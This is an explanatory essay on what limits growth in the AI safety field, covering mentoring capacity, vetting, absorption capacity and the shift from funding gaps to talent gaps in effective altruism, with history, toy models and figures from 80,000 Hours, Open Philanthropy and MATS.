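# Mentorship, vetting and absorption capacity as bottlenecks on the growth of AI safety

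## What it means for a field to have a bottleneck

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The field drew much of its early staff and money from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* dates the build-up of the field's skills and organisations to roughly 2016 to 2021. Its examples from that period include EA conferences and university groups, the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the AI programme of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). EA had about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, 450 of whom worked on AI safety, according to figures collected in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese,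 2022).

Since about 2019, many people in both communities have argued that plenty of newcomers want to join the field, but that it can supervise, fund and employ only some of them. This argument depends on what people in the field call a pipeline, the stages from first interest to paid work. A newcomer may first become interested through a podcast or a university group. They then train, often through an online course such as those run by BlueDot Impact, and do a supervised project, usually in a fellowship. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, typically lasting several months, in which an experienced researcher (the mentor) oversees a newcomer's work. MATS and SPAR run fellowships for researchers, while Horizon and IAPS run them for people going into policy. After the project, the newcomer needs a job or a grant.

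According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. These figures don't show how many of those in full-time roles would have joined the field without the course. As an illustration, the guide supposes that BlueDot made each of them only about 10% more likely to join.

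### Talent, money and the capacity to use them

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would add most to a field's output if the field had one more unit of it. The usual illustration, from the EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism*, compares two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has found nobody suitable in twelve months of active hiring. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it could not afford to hire several able people who wrote asking for work.

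If organisation A is limited mainly by a lack of skilled labour and organisation B mainly by a lack of money, then A is more talent-constrained and B is more funding-constrained. Another million dollars would help B a good deal but A only a little. The distinction therefore matters to the many people in EA who are choosing between working directly on a cause and earning money elsewhere to donate. Most real organisations fall somewhere between A and B, as the EA Forum entry points out.

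A third hypothetical organisation, C, has A's budget and B's promising applicants, but it cannot grow this year because its three senior researchers already supervise as many juniors as they can manage. C could be called talent-constrained if "talent" means senior staff, but then the word no longer describes the applicants, and a graduate who hears that the field lacks talent will draw the wrong conclusion about their own chances.

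C lacks absorption capacity, the number of newcomers that an organisation or a whole field can supervise, fund and employ productively in a given period. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described a situation much like C. Many talented juniors were arriving, but organisations lacked the capacity to absorb and develop them, and each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of the mentoring fell. These are impressions from interviews, which did not measure the size of the shortfall.

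Supervision is only one component of absorption capacity. *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization* also lists operations (the staff who run hiring rounds, onboard new employees and keep the organisation within the law), funding, and what it calls throughput. Throughput is the pace at which an organisation can take people on even when it has the candidates, managers and money. This is why the definition of absorption capacity includes a period of time, since a group that could double in two years may be unable to double in two months.

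### A small pipeline with a strict limit

Suppose that in one year 5,000 people want to enter the field, that fellowships offer 500 supervised places, and that employers have 100 jobs open. Suppose also that nobody gets a job without first holding a place, and that employers would be content with any of the 500. Then

new hires = min(interested people, supervised places, jobs) = min(5,000, 500, 100) = 100.

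Of the 5,000 people, 4,500 never get a supervised place, and 400 finish a fellowship but find no job. If a recruitment campaign doubles interest to 10,000, the field still hires 100 people, and the number who leave without a job rises from 4,900 to 9,900. Doubling the supervised places doesn't increase hiring either, because 1,000 trained people then compete for the same 100 jobs. Only adding jobs increases hiring, and only up to 500 jobs, when the number of supervised places becomes the limit.

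The campaign may still do some good, because the field can choose its 100 from a larger pool. If ability is normally distributed, the newcomers resemble those already interested, and selectors always pick the best, then the top 100 of 5,000 average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 100 of 10,000 average 2.67. Doubling the number of applicants therefore raises the average by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Real selectors make mistakes, and if their judgements correlate at 0.5 with true ability, the gain halves.

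The value of extra interest grows, however, if ability has a heavy tail, meaning that a few people are far more productive than the rest. 80,000 Hours thinks that talent is often like this. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a standard heavy-tailed curve, doubling the pool raises the average productivity of the top 100 by about 41%. The value of extra interest therefore depends largely on how ability is distributed, which nobody in this debate has measured well.

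The assumption that employers would take any of the 500 also matters. 80,000 Hours describes jobs that draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants, so some posts stay empty. Suppose that only 60 of the 500 trained people clear the employers' bar. The field then makes 60 hires and leaves 40 jobs open, which is Organisation A's situation on a larger scale. Doubling interest might lift the number who clear the bar to as many as 120, enough to fill all 100 jobs, provided that the fellowships could tell in advance who the stronger candidates were. A field can therefore have a surplus of interested people and still be short of suitable ones.

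### When one input can stand in for another

In practice, other resources can partly make up for a shortage at one stage, which a strict minimum does not allow for. *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?* lists senior researchers' mentoring time as one shortage and suggests exercises, a textbook and seminars that would train juniors using less of that time. If each newcomer needs two hours of a mentor's week and good written material saves half an hour of it, the mentors who now supervise 500 people can supervise about 667.

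The number of jobs can also grow. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient, discusses a shortage of people able to found new organisations. He observes that grantmakers (the staff who find, investigate and recommend grants for a funder) can find more founders by spending more time searching for them. Each new founder creates a new employer, so time spent at one stage adds jobs at another. Higher pay may also attract some of the missing talent. The EA Forum entry cites a 2014 suggestion by Vipul Naik that organisations which call themselves talent-constrained may pay too little, though it adds that there are considerations on the other side.

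One can put this into the invented example by measuring the useful work that a year's newcomers do, with today's level set at 100, and by letting every input contribute something:

work = 100 × (interested / 5,000)^0.1 × (places / 500)^0.3 × (jobs / 100)^0.6.

Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponents here are made up, and they give jobs the most weight and interest the least. More interest now raises output by improving selection, and more places raise it by improving preparation. More jobs increase output the most, but by less than the strict model implies, because the extra recruits rank lower on the same list.

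| Change | Work, strict minimum | Work, inputs partly replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the interested people | 100 | 107 |
| Twice the supervised places | 100 | 123 |
| Twice the jobs | 200 | 152 |
| Twice of everything | 200 | 200 |

Under the strict minimum, jobs are the bottleneck and adding more of any other input has no value. In the second model, being the bottleneck is a matter of degree, because jobs still rank first but how far ahead they are depends on how easily the other inputs can substitute for them.

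The ranking also doesn't determine how to spend additional money, because that depends on what each input costs. Someone can consistently accept that jobs are the scarcest input and still pay for a recruitment campaign. Suppose that a job costs $150,000 a year and that interesting one more person costs $100. In the second model, spending $150,000 on a job adds 0.6 points of work, while spending it on outreach brings in 1,500 people and adds about 2.7. If interesting a person costs $1,000 instead, outreach adds only 0.3 points, less than the job.

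This helps to explain why writers have named so many different bottlenecks in effective altruism. In *Collection of constraints in EA*, Agarwalla (2020) gathered posts from 2016 to 2020 in which writers blamed, among other things, weak networks, a lack of specific skills, too little willingness to take risks, and too little vetting (judging whether a person or project should get money or a job). Several of these inputs can be scarce at once, and a claim about one of them is informative only with some idea of how much an extra unit would add and what could substitute for it.

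### How large the field is

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic funding up to the middle of 2026 came to less than $5 billion, and it expects much more from the staff of AI companies. Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, supplied the 2025 figure privately, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Muehlhauser's figure for 2026 is similar, at about $1 billion, but he works at Coefficient, so it is not independent confirmation.

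Spending is a poor guide to how much work a field does. AI Impacts (2017) put spending on AI safety at $3.3 million in 2015, roughly double the year before, and noted that several key researchers later moved from charities and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their higher salaries raised the field's spending considerably but may not have raised its output as much.

Headcounts avoid that problem but have others. In 2022, McAleese listed organisations and used staff pages, publications and enquiries to estimate how many people at each worked on reducing existential risk from AI. He added independent researchers and counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. His estimate was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, with a range of 140 to 761 for the total. Readers disputed individual entries, and one thought 55 was a better estimate for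 non-technical workers. McAleese's total is also lower than the 450 EA members who worked on AI safety in 2021, according to figures he cites. Part-time work may explain some of the gap.

In September 2025 McAleese repeated the count and found about 1,100 workers, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post used this to project about 1,400 for 2026. A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because the 2025 count had missed staff at AI companies and university researchers whose work bears on safety.

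There is some support for that view. McAleese's 2025 list has only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, complains that AI companies have too few safety staff, but suggests that they might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would still allow for a few hundred. And if nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students hold full-time AI safety roles, a total of 1,100 would mean that almost everyone in the field had taken a BlueDot course. Either the headcount is too low or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety role. A total between 1,000 and 3,000 seems reasonable, and much of that range comes from differences in how AI safety work is defined.

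These numbers are rough, but they can be compared with the invented pipeline. In 80,000 Hours' guide, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026. The field grew by about 700 people in the three years between McAleese's two counts, or about 230 a year. That is ten fellows for each additional post, compared with five in the example. The true ratio is probably lower because the headcounts are incomplete, some fellows attend more than one programme or return to a degree, and others replace staff who leave.

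## From a shortage of money to a shortage of places, 2015 to 2020

Discussion of bottlenecks in effective altruism began as an argument against too much fundraising. In November 2015 Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, claimed in its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that the movement thought too much about money and too little about people. Its founders had started by asking how to spend money well, and its most distinctive career path was earning to give, or taking a highly paid job in order to donate. Todd thought people had found funding gaps because they were looking for them.

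Todd's example was a forum post whose author wanted 50–80% of members to earn to give in the long run, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets, can spend millions of dollars with a couple of staff. But GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had picked the foundation because it could use so much money. Someone who started instead with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that Todd considered short of researchers rather than funds, would conclude that most people should do the work themselves.

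In Todd's definition, a cause has a talent gap if adding a paid worker with a particular type of talent would produce much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. He suggested estimating this by asking leaders in the cause how much money they would trade for a good hire. When 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical research professors this question about an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year and two were in the millions. Todd accepted that money can always buy some talent, but hiring may be slow or require unusually high pay.

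AI safety was one of Todd's cases. FHI and a similar centre in Cambridge had recently won large grants for safety research, and he doubted they could fill all their posts with good people. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it judged this enough to cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. He also pointed out that progress in safety research is hard to check from day to day. A funder who hires someone indifferent to the risks cannot easily tell whether the work is useful, so in practice only people who care about the problem are worth hiring.

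Todd expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years. Open Philanthropy was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year but might eventually have $8 billion to spend, and he saw nothing that would increase the number of people doing direct work as quickly. He was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, according to figures he published on 80,000 Hours in 2021. It then held them level for several years, partly to build up its own staff. Todd had also expected donations from people earning to give to grow about tenfold within a couple of years. His later figures don't show this group separately, but giving across the whole movement grew only 2.6-fold in five years.

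Todd's definition counts a new worker's salary but not the time of the people who train and manage them. Suppose an organisation pays a new researcher $100,000 a year and values their work at $300,000. On Todd's definition, it is talent-constrained. But if the newcomer also takes up a quarter of a senior researcher's time, and the senior researcher's work is worth $1 million a year, the hire adds only $50,000 of value before salary. That is less than the salary, so the organisation would prefer to have the money. Todd was also comparing money with a worker who already had the right skills, so his argument can't be used to estimate how many untrained people the field could use.

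An early critic on the EA Forum objected that effective altruism had no overall talent gap, because each cause had its own. The critic estimated that work on global poverty lacked about 10 people but $86 million, the amount that 1,720 people might donate by earning to give. AI lacked about 50 people and needed little extra money. The critic had limited confidence in these numbers, especially the one for AI. There was no agreed way of counting, and Todd thought that campaigners against factory farming mainly lacked money, whereas the critic thought that animal causes lacked more than 100 people, the largest talent gap on the list. The two did agree that AI mainly lacked people, but a gap of 50 was small compared with the readership of the careers website advertising it.

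Employers also wanted something more specific than general ability. Joey (2017) wrote *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* as the founder of an organisation that was struggling to hire. Joey thought that groups trying to supply talent often focused on different people from the ones employers wanted, and that they paid too much attention to numbers and too little to quality.

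### The correction of November 2018

Three years after Todd's article, 80,000 Hours decided that the phrase "talent gap" was confusing people and accepted part of the blame. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* listed nine misconceptions, the first of which was that a field can be short of talent in general. It said AI safety needed particular kinds of people, including machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem and could open up new lines of work, and researchers who could turn a vague problem into definite questions. The field also needed operations staff who could run a non-profit of fewer than 50 people, and policy experts with a realistic chance of getting influential government jobs.

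The more specific the profile, the harder it is to find someone who fits it. A talent gap may therefore be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute, which is nearly the opposite of what many readers concluded from the 2015 article.

80,000 Hours also clarified that organisations can be held back by things other than a lack of money or staff. Some, like the hypothetical organisation C, have money and applicants but too few managers, while others struggle to coordinate their staff or are unsure what to do next. Several had described themselves this way in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), which had 37 respondents. An organisation can also lack both money and staff, for instance if its plan is simple to expand but needs many expensive specialists. Even an employer that would pay a great deal to keep its latest recruit may not want to hire again, because each hiring round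 takes time and may fail.

The most important correction for job seekers was that most applicants would be rejected even where the shortage was real. 80,000 Hours put the acceptance rate of a typical application process at 1–10%, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30%. It suggested that employers publish their ratios of applicants to hires, and it advised people to keep a backup plan. It still wanted those who might fit the scarce roles to try for them before considering earning to give.

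One objection to the suggestion that employers who cannot find staff should pay more was that existing staff might need raises too. If an organisation has ten staff on $100,000 each and raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the raises cost $100,000 and the newcomer costs $110,000. The extra person therefore adds $210,000 to the payroll, more than twice the old salary. The example assumes that fairness requires the same raise for everyone. An employer that can pay one specialist more without upsetting the others would spend much less.

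By then the labour market had already started to change. 80,000 Hours reported that some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. This is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' explanation that people who cannot get a job in a talent-constrained area lack the specific characteristics it needs. Some of them may have those characteristics, or could acquire them quickly, but the employer has no way to find out.

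### One employer's year and one applicant's

Open Philanthropy spent most of 2018 on such a search. In February it advertised for "generalist" research analysts, who would do work such as evaluating its past grants and examining the reasoning behind its choice of causes. The search had produced five new researchers by December, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

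Muehlhauser (2019), who led the search, described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Applicants sent in a résumé, took three paid work tests from home and had an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, along with one applicant who had done so well on the tests that a trial seemed unnecessary.

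More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Muehlhauser's main lesson was that the supply of talent was strong and Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. Staff usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and he doubted they could reduce this to less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so staff had no finished examples to show people and had not settled what good work looked like. Trialists found the programme more stressful than he had expected, partly because they did not know how staff would judge them. He thought complete training materials could take years to produce, and did not plan to run another trial on that scale soon.

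Todd interpreted the same events differently in a podcast interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He recalled Open Philanthropy hiring five of the 12 people on trial. It had actually hired four of them and one other person, but the error does not affect his argument. He said a foundation with billions of dollars could easily have afforded a sixth analyst, and inferred from its decision not to hire one that it was still short of people who could do the job well from the first day. He added that it might also lack managers, trainers or the ability to sort through applicants.

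The two accounts lead to different advice. If the candidates fell short, they should build their skills, but if the employer did, it should define its work better and write the guides, as Muehlhauser proposed to do. The hiring figures alone cannot show which account is right, because nobody saw how the rejected applicants would have done with proper training. But Muehlhauser had watched the trials and suspected that several of the people he turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in future. His account also explains why good candidates were hard to recognise, which a simple lack of skill does not explain.

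Muehlhauser found that wider advertising had made little difference. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources within Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Personal encouragement seems to have mattered more, since three of the five people hired might not have applied without it. Muehlhauser thought one of the tests had favoured people who already knew certain ideas, so these figures may understate what outsiders could do.

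Shortly before his report came out, one of the rejected applicants described the same job market under a pseudonym. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published in February 2019, lists 20 applications in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applicant completed 17 of the applications and abandoned three. The completed ones included one for a research grant and one for a post that the employer decided not to fill.

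The listed hours add up to 298, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work. An application to FHI's Research Scholars Programme took 50 hours and ended at the second work test. The application for Open Philanthropy's analyst job took 22 hours. Two others reached work trials and took 32 hours each. Only four of the 20 processes included any pay for the writer's time. The lost hours bothered the writer less than the contrast with what the community seemed to have been saying, that it badly needed people and that money was no longer the problem.

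Seventeen failures are weaker evidence about the applicant's ability than they look. If each application had an independent 1–10% chance of success, the range given by 80,000 Hours, the chance of getting no offer at all would be between 17% and 84%. A commenter on the same post had failed the same Open Philanthropy test but got a place on the Research Scholars Programme, after spending at least 220 hours in 2018 on changing career. The author knew several other people with excellent records who had applied for at least five jobs without success, but people in that position are more likely to know one another.

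The post is also better evidence about organisations close to the centre of effective altruism than about AI safety. Most of the jobs were in operations, grantmaking, community building or general research, and few called for technical work on AI. A medical graduate's experience is also poor evidence of whether the field was short of machine learning researchers. But the post does show that an able and willing person could follow the movement's advice for a year without finding a place in it.

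### Kulveit's answer to the surplus of people

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy had already described the underlying difficulty in an 80,000 Hours podcast. He compared effective altruism with Teach For America, which recruits and trains large numbers of graduates and has an obvious role for all of them, teaching in American schools. He said effective altruism had no standard task that could use a lot of people on its most valuable goals, and the closest was earning to give. He preferred to find good uses for the people already involved, and he did not think the movement needed 2,000 of them working on AI strategy.

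Members of the EA Forum called the missing task "Task Y". In response, Jan Kulveit, an organiser in the movement, proposed in March 2019 that the community build what he called a hierarchical networked structure. People would divide a large problem into smaller and smaller parts until each was small enough for a group or a single newcomer to take on.

Kulveit began with local groups. Nobody can coordinate 10,000 individuals, and even 200 local groups of different sizes are difficult, but 5 to 25 regional coordinators could manage it, each looking after 8 to 40 groups. He wanted to organise other work in the same way. A career adviser could send a student to a service that specialises in thesis topics, which could pass the student on to a coach who knows the subject. Kulveit guessed that such a system could serve about 100 times as many people as a single organisation that selects a few. A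 research institute with a long list of questions could keep the most important for its own staff and give others to affiliates or to participants in AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on projects in teams. A large foundation without time for a $10,000 application could leave it to a smaller funder, and leave still smaller applications to local organisers.

Kulveit blamed the existing queue on effective altruists' habits of trying to find the single best option and befriending people like themselves. Several hundred people with similar degrees and interests therefore reach the same conclusion about their careers and apply to be a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, while employers cannot fill more specialised posts. He estimated that, for some jobs, applicants together spend years of work competing with one another. This is plausible, because if 200 people each spent 20 hours on an application,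 about as long as the pseudonymous applicant spent on the analyst job, the total would be 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work.

Some commenters thought that almost any number of people could already do good by earning to give, because charities that pass cash directly to poor households could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars. Kulveit's side argued that extra money did little for causes that could not spend what they had. Earning to give also suits only some people. For example, a philosopher on a junior salary in Prague has little to donate.

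A more serious difficulty with his proposal is that somebody has to run the middle of the hierarchy. Regional coordinators and the leaders of small research groups must divide up the work, check the results and notice when a newcomer is stuck, and these were the skills employers could not find. Kulveit expected this objection and replied that newer members seemed as competent as those who had built the existing organisations, so they could build new ones. He may have been right about their ability, but Open Philanthropy had just found that it could not recognise ability in less than a month or two. He also admitted that there was no ready-made list of structures to create, and that working one out would take real intellectual effort. Within days another forum member, Toon Alfrink, suggested instead that the movement was short of people to vet projects.

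### Three stages, and then more money

In the November 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd divided the history of effective altruism into three stages, each with a different main bottleneck. Around 2012 the bottleneck was money. Staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year when they started, so $100,000 would have paid four of them. Then Open Philanthropy and other large donors arrived, and by about 2016 billions of dollars were available, but there were not ten times as many people to use them. Generally able young people were in demand at this stage. He thought the third stage had begun a couple of years before the interview, and that new graduates without special skills now found it, if anything, harder to get a job than in 2016.

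Todd thought the movement now lacked people with particular skills, and the organisational capacity to find, assess, train and manage newcomers and give them useful work. It had no counterpart to Teach For America that could take in a thousand people. He thought Teach First, a similar scheme in Britain, recruited about 5% of Oxford graduates. For technical AI safety he still emphasised skill, because anyone good enough at the research could usually find an employer with money to spend.

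Scarce money and scarce staff can also be hard to tell apart. Koehler remarked that when a funder has too few people to assess proposals, it gives money less freely, which looks to applicants like a lack of funds. Todd agreed, and gave a reason to expect the shortage of such people to grow with the money available. Grantmakers are more valuable when there are more grants to make, and managers are more valuable when there are more staff to hire.

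The three stages are Todd's recollection of a movement he helped to lead, and he presented them as a matter of degree. He had no good data on the number of people involved but guessed that it was growing by 30% a year. At that rate the number would have nearly tripled in four years, and he thought this growth had shrunk the surplus of money. He thought coordination might become the next bottleneck, or the movement might return to an earlier stage.

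Within a year he had changed his mind about the surplus. Writing on 80,000 Hours in July 2021, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. They were giving away only about 1% of it a year. The number of active members, at about 7,400, had grown by around 14% in the previous year, half as fast as he had guessed in the interview. He illustrated the change with round numbers, some of which he admitted were partly invented. He supposed that donors employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. The surplus is then

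yearly surplus = 0.02 × capital − 0.3 × members × $100,000.

Much of the new money belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Todd had warned that its value could easily fall by 80%. He estimated that FTX and the fortune behind Open Philanthropy were worth $39 billion together, and that the Open Philanthropy fortune had grown 2.6-fold from $8 billion, which leaves about $18 billion for FTX. The last column below subtracts that $18 billion from his $46 billion.

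| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion | $28 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Spendable each year | $200 million | $1,000 million | $560 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Yearly surplus | $125 million | $775 million | $335 million |

Even without FTX, the surplus in 2021 is more than twice as large as in 2015. But excluding FTX, capital grew 2.8-fold while membership tripled, so Todd's claim that funding had outgrown people depends on the FTX fortune, which no longer exists. The surplus also depends on the invented inputs, and at $250,000 per employee it disappears if FTX is excluded.

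Todd thought the money had created a need for senior researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could evaluate them. He would usually have preferred one more good person in such a role to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. Junior staff were valuable too, but the number of jobs for them depended on how many leaders there were to create those jobs. He counted about 40 suitable junior and supporting jobs that 80,000 Hours had advertised in two months, which implies about 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 early-career members of the movement wanted one. Todd added that the movement was also short of people to mentor new hires.

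## Supervisors: how mentoring time limits the number of new researchers

Someone who wants to do AI safety research can learn machine learning from textbooks and online courses, and read the main arguments about AI risk for free, without taking up anyone's time. But a course can't easily supply a problem worth working on, feedback on the attempt, practice in choosing what to try next, or a reference that employers trust.

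According to a survey MATS ran after its winter 2023–24 fellowship, mentors and fellows most often chose the project together, though some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list. One fellow reported that their research would have been far less valuable without the mentor's advice on direction. A team of mentors at New York University promised a one-hour weekly meeting for each project, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages typically within 48 hours.

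Research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and scope them well without guidance, takes longer to pass on. MATS had fellows rate their own taste on a ten-point scale, where 8 meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone and 10 meant they could lead a team. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points during the programme. Mentoring may not account for all of this rise, because people who spend ten weeks on research probably improve somewhat even without a mentor.

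A supervisor's reference may be the hardest part of mentoring to replace. An interviewee in MATS's late-2025 study dismissed ordinary academic references because every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS found that employers trust a calibrated assessment from a safety researcher they know. But a researcher can write one only after watching the newcomer work.

Fellows also get help from their peers. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers.

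### What an hour of mentoring costs

Nearly all the mentors that winter (95%) told MATS that time for one more fellow would come out of their own projects, and 20% said it would come out of time with their other fellows. Fellows communicated with their mentors for a median of two hours a week and a mean of three. With 63 fellows and 23 mentors, three hours per fellow comes to about eight hours a week for each mentor, or a fifth of a normal working week. This estimate counts any meeting with several fellows more than once, but it leaves out the time mentors spent choosing fellows, which could be considerable. Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, put 30 people through a training course lasting about a month and then kept ten.

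Mentors' answers to another question in the survey implied that they valued their time at about $690 an hour. At that rate, two hours a week for ten weeks would cost $13,800 per fellow, slightly more than the fellow's stipend of about $12,000. The hourly figure is rough. MATS asked mentors what grant they would have accepted in place of help from its staff and divided the answers by the hours they had saved, so the figure also includes the value of benefits other than time. Even at half that rate, a budget that lists only stipends, housing and offices leaves out a large cost.

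Mentors get something in return, such as help with a project or practice at supervising. Fewer mentors than expected said that the programme had advanced their own research. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks. On average, mentors thought they had become 18% better at mentoring. One planned to take two or three interns the following summer; without the programme, they would have felt confident taking only one or two. Some of the time spent mentoring therefore adds to future mentoring capacity.

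Judging by its own figures, MATS seems to have been limited more by money than by mentor time that winter, although it described mentor time as its limiting constraint. Most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for because the programme could not fund more. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour paid for about 18 extra fellows, more than a quarter of the total. Mentors still gave up some of their own research for each fellow they took.

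### How fast mentors can multiply

Money can add places only until the mentors have as many fellows as they can manage. After that the field needs more mentors, and if these come from the people whom existing mentors have trained, their number can grow only as fast as trainees mature. Suppose that each mentor trains k people over T years and that a share f of them then become mentors. If nobody leaves, the number of mentors is multiplied every T years by

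1 + kf.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each mentor trains three people over three years and a fifth of them become mentors. The number of mentors then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 in three years, or about 17% a year. If the number of applicants doubles every year, it grows eightfold in those three years, and the number of applicants per place rises by a factor of 8 / 1.6 = 5. A field that started with 1,000 applicants for 100 places would then have 8,000 for 160, and an applicant's chance of getting a place would fall from 10% to 2%.

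The table changes the invented values one at a time, except in the last row, where k has to fall along with T.

| Change | Mentors after three years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times as many | 17% |
| Each mentor trains six people, not three | 2.2 | 30% |
| 40% of trainees become mentors, not 20% | 2.2 | 30% |
| Each mentor trains three people in 18 months, not three years | 2.56 | 37% |
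| Trainees mature in 18 months, but each mentor still trains one a year | 1.69 | 19% |

Halving T has the largest effect, because the new mentors can train a second generation within the three years. However, this requires mentors to take on people twice as fast. If they still train only one a year, k falls to 1.5 and most of the gain disappears. The yearly intake per mentor and the share of trainees who become mentors therefore matter more than shortening T alone. These two have the same effect in the formula, but doubling the intake roughly doubles the supervision hours, while raising the share adds none.

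The formula ignores departures. If a fifth of the original mentors stop within three years, the factor falls from 1.6 to 1.4, and growth falls to about 12% a year. Better training could not keep up with applicants whose number doubles every year, because 1 + kf would have to equal 8. If a fifth of trainees became mentors, each mentor would have to train 35 people in three years. Even if every trainee became a mentor, each mentor would have to train seven.

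The chosen value of k is at least realistic. MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, which is at most 4.5 fellows per mentor, or about 3.3 in three years. But many mentors took part for only some of that time, and some also supervise people elsewhere.

It's less clear that a fellow counts as fully trained. MATS's research phase lasts ten weeks, but its staff think most people need years to develop the skills to contribute. They therefore prefer applicants who are already 90% of the way there, as yams, Jones and colleagues explained in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, May 2024). A short fellowship can find such people and help them finish their training, but it relies on somebody else having done most of it.

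Applications to MATS have grown almost as fast as in the invented example. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports 429 applicants for winter 2023–24 and about 2,200 for summer 2026, which is growth of about 90% a year. About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so some of the growth comes from rejected applicants trying again. Recent cohorts have had about 120 fellows, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The number of applicants per place has risen from about 7 to about 18.

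The growth in mentors doesn't fit the model at all. Recent MATS cohorts have had about 100 mentors, up from 23 in winter 2023–24, an increase of about 80% a year. Training people at anything like the model's invented values could not produce that many in two and a half years. MATS must have recruited most of them from people who could already supervise, which raises the question of how many more such people there are.

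### Unmatched mentors

In *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, Raymond Arnold (writing as Raemon, 2021) thought there were few mentors to spare. He used "mentorship" to mean helping someone learn skills, plan a career and pick up context, and "management" to mean working out what an organisation needs to do and who should do it. He guessed that management was effective altruism's biggest bottleneck and mentorship a close second. The best mentors he knew were already busy with both, which took time from other valuable work, and people with more free time were usually less qualified. A newcomer who has read the well-known posts can tell someone newer what to read, but will not know much of what the posts leave out.

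Raemon gave the example of readers misunderstanding 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps. A mentor can correct such a mistake in a minute. In an exchange with a reader, he estimated that advice takes about two years to get from conversation into print, by which time it may be out of date. He concluded that the community had no spare resources for mentoring, and that capacity would grow only through long-term investment in people who later became mentors.

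He also thought that encouragement was useful and took very little time. Some people he knew had become more ambitious after someone they respected invited them to lunch and told them their work mattered. He called people who do this "mysterious old wizards" and wanted somewhat more of them, though he had tried to check whether they were important and found no clear answer.

The essay contains no counts, and one reader, G Gordon Worley III, had a different impression. He had seen plenty of people mentor well while a programme arranged it for them, then stop once they left. He inferred that many good mentors were available but did not start mentoring relationships on their own. Raemon found this helpful and agreed that making these relationships easier to start was an obvious improvement.

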